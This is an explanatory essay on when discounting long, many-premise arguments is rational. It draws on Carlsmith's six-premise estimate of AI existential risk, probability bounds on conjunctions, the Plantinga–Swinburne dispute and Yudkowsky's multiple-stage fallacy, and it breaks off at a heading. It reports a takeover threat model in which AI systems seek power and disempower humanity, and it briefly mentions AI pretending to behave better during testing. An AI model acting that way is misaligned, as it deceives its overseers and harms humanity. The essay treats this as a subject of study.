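# Why arguments with many unusual premises are discounted, and when the discount is rational

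## What it means to discount an argument with many premises

Discounting an argument means giving its conclusion less credence than the argument would support if taken at face value. People often discount long, strange arguments, including those in ancient history or medicine, without being able to say which claim is false. One example is the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It depends on claims about future technology, what companies and governments will do with it, and how well people could recover from their mistakes, most of which are unfamiliar to new listeners. Discounting can be good inference or an error, depending largely on what the listener is reacting to.

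### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives one of the most explicit versions of the argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. If people build agents much more intelligent than themselves and get the agents' goals wrong, those agents may have reason to seek power over people. Carlsmith splits this worry into six premises about what happens by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming every earlier premise is true.

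| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works in the real world. | 65% | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. | 80% | 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 0.52 × 0.40 = 0.208 |
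| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 0.208 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 0.135 × 0.40 ≈ 0.054 |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 0.054 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051 |

The result is about 5%, and two premises at 40% each account for most of the reduction. The first is that safe systems will be difficult to build. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, but he is unsure how often a system would successfully pretend to be better behaved than it is. The second is that large damage will grow into total loss of control. He points out that a trillion dollars in damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human self-government. He gave the last premise 95% and says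 he had hardly thought about it.

Carlsmith treats these numbers as rough. When he put in pessimistic and optimistic values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for ways the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. For instance, somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, put the probability that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. That figure has no 2070 deadline, so it is not strictly an update of the earlier one.

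### Credence, conjunction and conditional probability

A premise is a claim that an argument uses to support its conclusion. The percentages in the table are credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is very sure of being alive now, fairly sure of surviving until the next conference, and less sure that the talk there will go well. A credence need not rest on a count of past cases. Carlsmith's 65% is a judgment, since there is no record of other planets that built such systems.

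A conjunction is the claim that several statements are all true. The 5% is a credence in the conjunction of all six premises. To reach it, Carlsmith needed conditional probabilities, each of which is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the conditional probability of S given T as

P(S | T) = P(S and T) / P(T).

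With S as the second premise and T as the first, this is 0.52 / 0.65 = 0.80, the figure in the table. Rearranging the definition gives the rule for the whole chain:

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

The later figures are easy to misread because each assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise is his credence that humanity loses power if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. His 2021 credence that the first five premises are all true is the product of their figures, 5.4%. People disagree about whether such conditional judgments can be made well, as part of a dispute over what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

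The last term is the prior, the credence a person has in a claim before hearing an argument or report about it. A reader who hasn't heard Carlsmith's argument might think there is a 0.1% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. That is her prior, and how far she should move from it depends on how much she learns from the fact that someone can produce this argument.

Under these definitions, a reader who accepts all six of Carlsmith's figures and ends at 5% has discounted nothing, because the product already includes the uncertainty of the premises. If a speaker instead presents the six premises as things that will happen, the conclusion taken at face value is close to certain. A listener who gives each premise an 80% chance, conditional on the ones before, arrives at about 26%, which is a heavy discount that follows from ordinary multiplication of the probabilities.

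### Five reasons for discounting

The ordinary reason to discount an argument with many premises is that each premise is uncertain. Length matters only because extra premises add doubt. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his six-premise argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is again about 5%. The result is similar because each of the three premises contains more of the uncertainty.

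Length can also weaken conviction when no one doubts the premises. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that a proof can become only probable if the argument is long enough. Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that Hume attributed this to a loss of force, with conviction fading as the mind passes through many connected steps, even if each step alone admits no doubt. Hume classed this as "unphilosophical probability", which, Mattey notes, philosophers did not respect as they did other probable reasoning. They were right about the arithmetic, because if every step has a probability of one, so does the whole chain. A listener who feels less sure at the end of such a chain needs another reason for the doubt.

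Unfamiliar premises are a separate reason to discount an argument. Carlsmith reports that his whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of the future of this type generally turn out wrong, often in ways their authors never discussed. This doubt comes from strangeness, so it would apply even to a bizarre prediction with a single premise, but not to a train journey with six connections on a familiar line. It also varies with the listener, because a premise that sounds outlandish to a lawyer may be routine to an AI researcher. Carlsmith tried, "hazily" by his own account, to build this doubt into his six probabilities, so a reader who lowers his 5% further because the story sounds too specific may be counting the same doubt twice.

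The speaker may be unreliable. Source reliability is how closely a speaker's claims track the truth, and money, friendship and status can all reduce it. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025 for Anthropic, an AI company, where he expected to receive equity, and he acknowledges "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". Equity gives its holder a reason to play down dangers that might lead to costly restrictions. Yet one commenter on his post observes that many outsiders suspect the opposite, that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Suspecting a motive is therefore not enough to decide whether to revise the speaker's number up or down.

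Arguments can also reach a listener for reasons other than truth, a process called argument selection. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory and finding it obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He then read other crackpots and found them all convincing, even though their theories contradicted each other, so he concluded that his sense of being convinced was useless in ancient history. He reasons that if false arguments sound as good as true ones, a good-sounding argument is no evidence and the listener should keep his prior.

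The economist Philip Trammell, quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), adds a mechanism that depends on an argument's length. Suppose people hear a case in rounds, misjudge each round's strength by some random error, and leave if they find a round weak. After several rounds, most of those who remain are believers, whether or not the claim is true. When the case is a long chain of individually plausible steps, the sceptics leave at different points and each one's objection looks wrong to nearly everyone else, so the believers feel very secure. Carlsmith describes something similar among the people he talks to most about AI risk, who are "heavily selected" for being worried about it.

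The filter does not make the claim false, however, and listeners can look for evidence that has not passed through it. Raemon, a commenter under Noosphere89's post, was at first reluctant to accept the AI argument because it was complex and he could imagine clever people talking him into it. But his discount responded to evidence. Over four years he read the critics' replies, found that many of them missed the main points, and moved towards the conclusion. This is one person's recollection, and Noosphere89 replied that selection still limits how much anyone can learn from arguments.

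Finally, the listener may have missed an error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that anyone who calculates a risk is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument,

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The reader whose prior was 0.1% finds no fault in Carlsmith's reasoning but thinks there is a 30% chance that it contains a serious error, in which case she would return to her prior. Her credence is therefore 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.001 × 0.3, or about 3.5%. If she thought the risk would be 10% if the argument were flawed, the same formula would give 6.5%. Allowing for error moves a credence towards what the reader would believe without the argument, which can mean raising it. Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with cases where it rises. Suppose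 a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the disaster. Her estimate should then be about one in a million.

Two of these reasons, uncertain premises and missed errors, are about length, since each added step is another claim to doubt and another chance to make a mistake. Unfamiliarity is about how strange the argument seems. Doubts about the speaker and about selection depend on how the argument reached the listener, so they can apply even to a short, ordinary claim, such as a salesman's. The reasons overlap in practice, since Trammell's filter has a stronger effect on long arguments and people tend to question a speaker's motives when the conclusion is odd.

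### Low credence and inaction

Discounting an argument's conclusion to 1% does not show that it can be ignored. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends a rule from ordinary risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely disregard it. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home someone who is having one is far worse. The staff need not believe that each patient is ill. Price also cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For a technology that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests, very crudely, that the acceptable risk is at most that of commercial aviation, about one serious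 accident in 10 million flights. A 1% risk is 100,000 times higher, and a 1% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

The obvious objection is that the rule lets anyone justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money by making an enormous threat that has a tiny probability of being carried out. Price accepts the point but denies that it applies here, because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply works for a listener who puts the probability at 1%, but is weaker for one who has discounted it to one in a billion. Price also advises relying on the expertise of those raising the alarm, which will not help if they are the people she distrusts. His rule shows that a small risk can deserve study and precaution, but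 choosing between particular precautions still requires comparing their downsides and how much danger each would remove.

Alexander's essay shows how easily people confuse belief with action. His reasoning supports keeping his prior, but he also says he will refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the arguer is right, which follows only if his prior was zero.

### When a discount is a bias

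According to *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014), psychologists who study judgment use "bias" for a systematic departure from the standards of probability and decision theory, not an occasional mistake. In experiments in the 1960s, participants watched coloured chips being drawn from a bag and said how confident they were about the mix inside. They revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by less than required by Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a given piece of evidence should move a credence. The experimenters knew the revisions were too small because they had filled the bags and could calculate the right answer. Nobody can calculate the right probability of an AI catastrophe this way, so it is much harder to show that anyone is biased about it.

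Thomas Kelly's *Bias* likewise treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm, and counts accuracy among the norms. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that the relevant norm is fitting one's beliefs to one's evidence. The reviewer argues that people who long ago believed the sun circles the earth were wrong but followed the evidence they had. The reviewer's standard is more useful for discounting, because under a norm of accuracy, consistent sceptics about AI risk would count as biased if the catastrophe came, and consistent believers would if it did not, however well either group had reasoned.

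A discount is a bias when it departs in a predictable direction from what the listener's own evidence supports. Two people with different evidence can discount the same argument by very different amounts without either being biased. Inconsistency within one person is stronger evidence of bias. A sceptic who gives Carlsmith's conclusion 5% when the argument has three premises and 0.1% when the same content is split into six is reacting to the presentation. Someone who dismisses a long, speculative case for danger but accepts an equally long and speculative case for safety is also being inconsistent. Believers can be biased too, for instance if they spend years among people who share their worry and don't allow for how that group was selected.

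## What probability theory says about many premises

Arithmetic partly determines how much doubt a long argument deserves for its length alone. The chain rule, which produced Carlsmith's 5%, multiplies together the probability of each premise given the ones before it. It is exact for any number of premises, however they are related. If each of ten premises has a 95% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

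People often judge how likely each premise is on its own, though, and these separate probabilities don't determine the chance that all the premises are true. Ten premises that are each 95% likely have about a 60% chance of all being true if they are independent, meaning that the truth or falsity of some doesn't change the chances of the others. If they aren't independent, the chance can be a good deal higher or somewhat lower.

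### The sum of the uncertainties

Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, examine how low it can go. They define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false, and start from a theorem that probability theorists already knew. If a conclusion C follows validly from premises A₁ to Aₙ, so that it cannot be false while they are all true, its uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of theirs:

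u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of each premise's chance of being false. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates this with two broken matches in a matchbox, one 0.9 of the box's length and the other 0.8. Laid lengthwise, they total 1.7 box lengths, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit. In the same way, two claims with probabilities of 90% and 80% have at least a 70% chance of both being true, and anything that follows from them is at least 70% probable.

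For premises that are each 95% likely on their own, the chance that all are true has these limits:

| Number of premises | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

Suppose there are 100 equally likely states of the world, and each premise is false in five of them. If ten premises are all false in the same five states, all ten are true in the other 95, which is the upper limit. If no two are false in the same state, all ten are true in only 50, which is the lower limit. With twenty premises, the lower limit is zero. In general, the upper limit is the probability of the least likely premise, although people in experiments sometimes rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts.

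Adams and Levine also show that the lower limit can be reached. If a valid argument needs every one of its premises, some consistent set of probabilities makes the conclusion as uncertain as the sum of the premises' uncertainties allows. Twenty premises, each 95% likely, can therefore validly imply a conclusion with no chance of being true. This requires an odd pattern in which no two premises are ever false together. Assuming independence gives a less extreme answer, but Adams and Levine stress that this is an empirical assumption that logic does not supply. It would be doubtful in Carlsmith's argument, since whatever makes safe systems hard to build might also make the damage from unsafe ones hard to contain. He avoided the problem by estimating conditional probabilities.

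The theorem applies only to valid arguments. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. Edgington points out that this person must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if the three are playing tennis, the same two figures are consistent with any credence that Mary will beat Sue, because Sue can beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue. Informal arguments often omit a premise they need to be valid. A listener who suspects such a gap is doubting an unstated premise, and can consistently hold a credence in the conclusion below the theorem's minimum.

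### How more premises make the conclusion less precise

In many arguments, the premises make the conclusion likely but not certain. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, give limits on the conclusion's probability in such cases. Let σ be the lowest possible probability that all the premises are true, and β the probability of the conclusion if they are all true. The conclusion's probability then lies between βσ and βσ + 1 − σ. The lower limit comes from assuming that the conclusion is false whenever a premise is false, and the upper limit from assuming that it is true in those cases.

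The width of this interval is 1 − σ, so it grows with every uncertain premise. With ten premises at 95% and β at 90%, the probability of the conclusion lies between 45% and 95%. With twenty such premises, it can lie anywhere from 0% to 100%. Wallmann and Kleiter call this widening "degradation". In their example, three premises have probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95%, and the conclusion is 80% likely if all three are true, so its probability lies between 52% and 87%. They then add a fourth premise at 80% and suppose that the conclusion is only 10% likely if all four are true. The interval becomes 4.5% to 59.5%. The extra uncertain premise widens it, and the drop from 80% to 10% moves it down.

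A longer list of premises therefore makes the conclusion less precise, which is different from making it less likely. The reasoner also loses no precision if she keeps the shorter argument alongside the longer one. Suppose that E₁ is 70% likely and would make H 80% likely. H is then between 56% and 86% likely. Suppose also that E₂ is 80% likely, and that E₁ and E₂ together would make H 80% likely. If she uses only this longer argument, the range is 40% to 90%. If she uses both arguments, it is 56% to 86% again. So a person who already has a good short argument for a claim has no reason to become less sure of it on hearing a long one. Wallmann and Kleiter are dissatisfied with this result because it means that in probability logic the more specific information often has no effect at all.

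### A floor for the conclusion

The probability that all the premises are true is easy to mistake for the probability of the conclusion. The two are connected by the total-probability formula:

P(C) = P(C | all) P(all) + P(C | not all) P(not all),

where "all" means that every premise is true. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed calculations has the same form, with the soundness of the argument in place of the truth of the premises.

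Suppose ten premises guarantee a conclusion, C, and have a 60% chance of all being true. If C has a 30% chance of being true when at least one premise is false, its probability is 1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 72%. It is 60% only if C cannot be true when a premise is false. The probability that all the premises are true is therefore the minimum probability of the conclusion, and how much more likely the conclusion is depends on the other ways it could be true.

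Other routes to the conclusion matter most when the product is small. By Carlsmith's figures, his six premises have a 5.1% chance of all being true, so in the remaining 94.9% of cases at least one is false. He would add a percentage point or two for other routes, which implies a 1% or 2% chance of catastrophe in those cases. The six premises hardly bear on that chance. A reader who accepts all six of his figures but puts it at 10% should arrive at 0.051 + 0.949 × 0.10, or about 15%.

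The chance of C when a premise fails is an average over different kinds of failure. If Carlsmith's first premise is false and nobody can build such systems by 2070, the catastrophe he describes can hardly happen by then. It could still happen if only the second premise, about incentives, is false. His 5% is the probability that events will go just as the six premises describe, so the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in some way is at least 5%. Likewise, if a case for safety needs ten premises and they have a 60% chance of all being true, safety is at least 60% likely, and may be much more likely if there are other ways for things to go well.

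### Accepting each premise and doubting the whole

Two puzzles from philosophy show that a person can reasonably accept every premise and still reject the conjunction. In the lottery paradox, there are a million tickets and exactly one will win. It is reasonable to think that any given ticket will lose, since its chance of winning is one in a million. Yet the conjunction, that every ticket will lose, is certainly false. This is the worst case that Adams and Levine describe. Only one ticket wins, so no two premises can be false together, and the uncertainty of the conjunction is therefore the full sum of the premises' uncertainties, which is a million times one in a million, or one.

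The preface paradox is closer to ordinary argument. An author believes each statement in her book but says in the preface that there are bound to be mistakes. If the book has 1,000 statements, each with an independent 99.5% chance of being true, the chance that it contains no error is about 0.7%. She should expect about five mistakes. She would have corrected any she knew of, so her inability to name one does not count against her doubt.

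Edgington uses the two puzzles to argue against sorting attitudes into belief, disbelief and neither. On that scheme, it seems compelling that anyone who believes two things may also believe their conjunction, and repeating this step leads to the absurd belief that no ticket will win. The difficulty disappears with degrees of belief, because confidence in the conjunction of two nearly certain claims is only slightly lower than confidence in either one, but can fall a little more with each claim added.

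However, the puzzles do not justify every vague doubt. Suppose a listener gives a conclusion 10% and agrees that it follows validly from six premises. The conclusion's uncertainty is 90%, so the premises' uncertainties must add up to at least 90%, and at least one of them must be 15% or more. She need not know which premise that is. But if she says on reflection that each premise is 99% likely, the conclusion must be at least 94% likely, and her credences are inconsistent. A listener can reject the conclusion of a longer argument with less doubt about each premise. With 60 premises, the same 10% credence would require an average uncertainty of only 1.5% per premise.

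### The dispute over dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion have argued over whether this arithmetic defeats long historical arguments. Alvin Plantinga raised the problem in "Why Necessary?", a section of *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). Plantinga, a Christian, wanted to show that historical evidence alone cannot support firm belief in Christian doctrine, so faith must have another source. His main target was Richard Swinburne, who had used general evidence for God, and then historical evidence, to argue for the central Christian claims.

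Plantinga split the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given background knowledge and the earlier steps. He meant these estimates to be generous.

| Step | Plantinga's estimate | Running product at midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| God would make some revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 | 0.86 |
| Jesus' teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian claims | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.68 |
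| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.48 |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| The extension of those teachings is true | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.34 |

Plantinga reports the result as at least 0.35, or at least 0.21 with the low end of each range. He concludes that the sensible attitude on this evidence would be agnosticism. He says it is "ludicrous" to assign real numbers to such claims, but thinks that vaguer reasoning must still roughly follow the same rules. Under his "principle of dwindling probabilities", a person arguing this way has to multiply the probabilities of the steps and may not add each probable step to the background knowledge as if it were settled.

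In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, taken from a 2004 paper, Swinburne points out that a conclusion can be true even if a premise in the argument for it is false. For instance, God might have endorsed the teaching of the church that Jesus founded even if it was not a sensible extension of Jesus's own teaching. Plantinga had allowed for such cases by writing "at least", but Swinburne complains that he took the matter no further. How much these cases add to the conclusion's probability depends on the details, and Swinburne admits that his example is not very probable.

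Swinburne also argues that long conjunctions can be highly probable. If 90 widgets picked at random from 100 are all red, there may be a 90% chance that the other ten are red too. That prediction combines ten claims, one for each remaining widget, and their probabilities, each given the ones before, must average about 99%. A page of a serious history of Julius Caesar may contain many claims and still be very likely to be true throughout, because the claims fit together and the evidence for them is good. Judging the page requires looking at that evidence, not just counting the claims. Astronomers accept that the object Cygnus X-1 is a black hole, although, as William Lane Craig, another philosopher of religion, notes, this identification also rests on a series of hypotheses, including general relativity and estimates of the object's mass and size.

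The most widely applicable reply concerns when the evidence comes in. Timothy McGrew made his case in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004). According to Craig, McGrew thought Plantinga had kept the evidence fixed while adding more and more to the hypothesis. A historical argument brings in new evidence as it goes along. Timothy and Lydia McGrew defended the argument in *On the historical argument* (2006), a rejoinder to Plantinga. In *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018), Lydia McGrew describes the mistake as confusing a prior probability with a posterior one, the probability after the evidence has come in. Testimony about the resurrection is evidence for the resurrection, and since a resurrection by God requires that God exists, it can also be evidence for the argument's first step, that God exists.

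An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the probability that God exists starts at 50% and the probability of the resurrection at 5%. New testimony is 100 times more likely if the resurrection happened than if it did not, whether or not God exists. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the resurrection rise from 5:95 to 500:95, a probability of 84%. That is well above the initial 50% for God's existence, which has itself risen to about 92%. Multiplication still gives the right answer if every factor takes the testimony into account: 0.916 for God's existence times 0.917 for the resurrection if God exists is 0.84. Someone who forgets to update the first factor gets 0.5 × 0.917, or 46%, and wrongly concludes that the probability has dwindled.

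According to Craig, Plantinga agreed with McGrew's analysis and said he had objected only to Swinburne's original formulation. Swinburne maintains that he introduced the evidence gradually even in that formulation, but concedes that he did not spell this out in terms of probability.

Thomas Crisp later tried to revive a version of the objection, and Lydia McGrew's paper sets out to refute it. On the same evidence, the resurrection can never be more probable than the existence of some god. So if the testimony hardly raises the probability of a god, it cannot make the resurrection very likely either. Crisp thought it hard to say how likely such testimony would be if there were a god. Even if it were twice as likely with a god as without one, a 50% prior probability of a god would rise only to 67%.

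McGrew replies that the ratio can be large, and that people can often judge a ratio without knowing either of its figures. She imagines never having heard of Croatia and then getting an e-mail with philosophical questions from a man who says he lives there. She would have no idea how likely Croatians are to write to her, but she could still reasonably conclude that the man exists, and therefore that at least one Croatian does. This is a good answer to the claim that evidence for something specific cannot give much support to something general, but it does not establish that the testimony about the resurrection is strong. McGrew accepts that the testimony would be poor evidence if fraud or hallucination explained it well, and she relies on detailed historical work to argue that they do not.

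One part of Plantinga's principle still holds. On fixed evidence, adding a claim lowers the probability that all the claims are true, unless the new claim is certain given the others. Someone who shows that a step is probable and then treats it as known will end up too confident. But the number of steps alone does not show that the conclusion is improbable. Showing that requires estimating the probability of each step on all the evidence, including the evidence for later steps, and judging that other routes to the conclusion add little to its probability.

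The same applies to Carlsmith's 2021 figures. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power in ways nobody intended, that would be direct evidence for his fourth premise and strong evidence for the three before it. If it established all four, the product of the two remaining probabilities would be 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%.

### Adding a premise and adding evidence

Making an argument longer can therefore weaken or strengthen it. A new claim that the conclusion depends on gives the argument another way to fail, while a separate reason for the conclusion gives it another way to succeed. If ten premises each have an independent 95% chance of being true, an argument that needs all of them has about a 60% chance of having only true premises. If the same premises form two separate arguments of five, either of which would be enough, there is about a 95% chance that at least one argument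 has only true premises.

Adams and Levine give an example with many more premises. A telephone survey asks 1,000 people which party they support, and each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong. If all 1,000 say they are Democrats, it would be rash to conclude that all of them are, because every answer would have to be right. It is much safer to conclude that more than 900 are. That conclusion is false only if at least 100 answers are wrong. The expected number of wrong answers is 20, so the chance of 100 or more is at most 20/100, or 20%. This limit holds however the errors are correlated, and if they are independent, the chance is tiny. The conclusion doesn't depend on any single answer, so a thousand uncertain premises can support it well.

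New evidence can also make an unlikely hypothesis likely. Wallmann and Kleiter describe a hypothesis that starts at 10%. Two pieces of evidence, each slightly more likely if the hypothesis is false, lower its probability to between 7% and 8%. A third then raises it to between 92% and 98%. This third observation was 400 times more likely if the hypothesis was true (a 40% chance) than if it was false (a 0.1% chance). Adding it to a list of predictions beforehand would have made the whole list less likely to come true. Once someone has made the observation, however, it is evidence, and its low probability beforehand no longer counts against the hypothesis.

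A listener can often tell which kind of addition a claim is by removing it. If the argument fails without the claim, it was a needed premise, and its uncertainty carries over to the conclusion. If most of the support remains, the claim was a further line of evidence. But several arguments for the same conclusion may share a premise. If two arguments both depend on a premise that is only 70% likely, the chance that at least one of them has all its premises true is at most 70%, however many other reasons each contains.

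## The dispute over multiplying probabilities stage by stage

The chain rule gives a good answer only if its input probabilities are good. A stage-by-stage estimate splits an outcome into steps, rates each step and multiplies the ratings. Yudkowsky argues that people who do this tend to get a number that is much too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example comes from American politics.

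### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, known for accurate election forecasts, estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump was ahead in the polls, but Silver thought Trump still had to survive six stages. A reference article titled *multiple stage fallacy* lists them as a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the early votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which he reported as 2%.

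He soon raised his estimate for Trump, who went on to win the nomination. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* puts the estimate at about 5% in September, and Fortune (2016) reports that it was 12% or 13% in early January, before anyone had voted.

An event with a 2% chance sometimes happens, as Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out, so the result alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong. Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable, but he objects to Silver's figures for the last two stages. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four, and on Silver's figures he should then have had a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 74%. The gap is large, though this isn't a perfect test, because the traders also knew how many delegates Trump had won and who was left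 to oppose him.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, also point out that all seventeen candidates had to survive scrutiny, do well in early states and collect delegates. If each had the same 1.6% chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win. Silver could reply that some of his stages applied only to Trump, as the Bar-Yams concede, but he would then have needed a reason to think that the leader in the polls faced worse odds than his rivals. Silver later said that he had "acted like a pundit". According to Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver thought that his prior should have been 10% to 12%.

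### Failing to condition on earlier stages

Yudkowsky first objects that people estimate the probability of later stages from present conditions, when they should assume that every earlier stage has succeeded. He suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, not a Trump who had just won a string of primaries. Silver certainly understood conditional probability, but Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. Even someone who tries to condition on the earlier stages may therefore not adjust their estimate enough.

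An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an argument has six premises and that there are two ways the world might be. There is a 20% chance of a world in which each premise has a 95% chance of being true, and an 80% chance of a world in which each has a 40% chance. Within either world the premises are independent. Anyone rating a single premise should say

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 51%.

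Six ratings of 51% multiply to 1.8%. The true probability that all six hold is

0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.40⁶ = 0.147 + 0.003 = 15%,

which is more than eight times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the favourable world, where the premises hold together. The chain rule gives the same 15% if the later ratings rise as they should:

| Premise | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
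|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 60% | 31% |
| 3 | 72% | 22% |
| 4 | 82% | 18% |
| 5 | 89% | 16% |
| 6 | 92% | 15% |

In the fourth row, three true premises are much more likely in the favourable world, so learning of them raises that world's probability from 20% to 77%. The fourth premise then has a probability of 0.77 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.40, or 82%. Its probability has risen only because the reasoner has learned which world she is probably in.

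In his replies to Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith suggests that when one underlying fact would make several stages likely, that fact should be a premise. For Trump, it might be that he was a very effective campaigner. A forecaster would estimate how likely that was, then estimate Trump's chance of the nomination if it was true and if it was false. This is easier than intuitively adjusting six probabilities to account for how the stages affect one another.

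### Trusting a rival who keeps being right

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff, including Yudkowsky, are very pessimistic about AI. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, he gives another reason for high conditional probabilities. The future usually surprises people, so if it follows the first one or two stages that somebody named in advance, then whatever process produced the list was "probably onto something", and the later stages deserve more trust too.

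By 2023 this had grown into a broader argument about disagreement. People often multiply the probabilities of an argument's premises because someone else believes the argument and they don't. When a premise they thought unlikely turns out to be true, that is evidence for the other person's whole view. They should then move towards that person's estimates, even if they can't reconstruct the reasoning behind them and so understand the subject hardly any better. Similarly, an investor who has lost money betting against the market on three companies should hesitate before doing it with a fourth, even if she is no better at valuing companies than before.

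A mathematical result about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time, points in the same direction. Suppose a simple procedure generates a series of statements consistent with what the reasoner assumes. If the reasoner conditions on all the statements so far, its probability for the next one approaches certainty as the series goes on. The result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't establish how much confidence three or six successes justify.

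If the favourable world in the two-world example is the one where the rival is right, three successes raise the doubter's trust in the rival from 20% to 77%. The rise is this large only because the doubter gave each premise a 40% chance and the rival gave each 95%. If the doubter had given each premise 80%, the same successes would raise her trust only to 30%, because she too would have expected them.

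There may also be more than one rival. Suppose the doubter gives 10% to a pessimist who rates all six premises at 95%, and 10% to an optimist who rates the first three at 95% and the rest at 10%. The optimist might expect powerful AI soon but think it will be safe. If the first three premises come true, the doubter's trust in both rivals rises equally. The probability of the fourth premise then rises only from 43% to 50%, compared with a rise from 51% to 82% when the pessimist was the only rival. The argument is right that successes should raise trust in a rival, but this applies to every rival who predicted them.

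Carlsmith has a related doubt. He sees no obvious real-world connection between how hard it is to make AI safe, when powerful AI will arrive and how well society will respond. The best common factor he could suggest was that "Eliezer is right about stuff", meaning Yudkowsky. That would be a good reason to link the premises for someone who thinks Yudkowsky's judgment is similar on technology and politics, but less so for someone who thinks he understands one better.

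### Leaving out alternative routes

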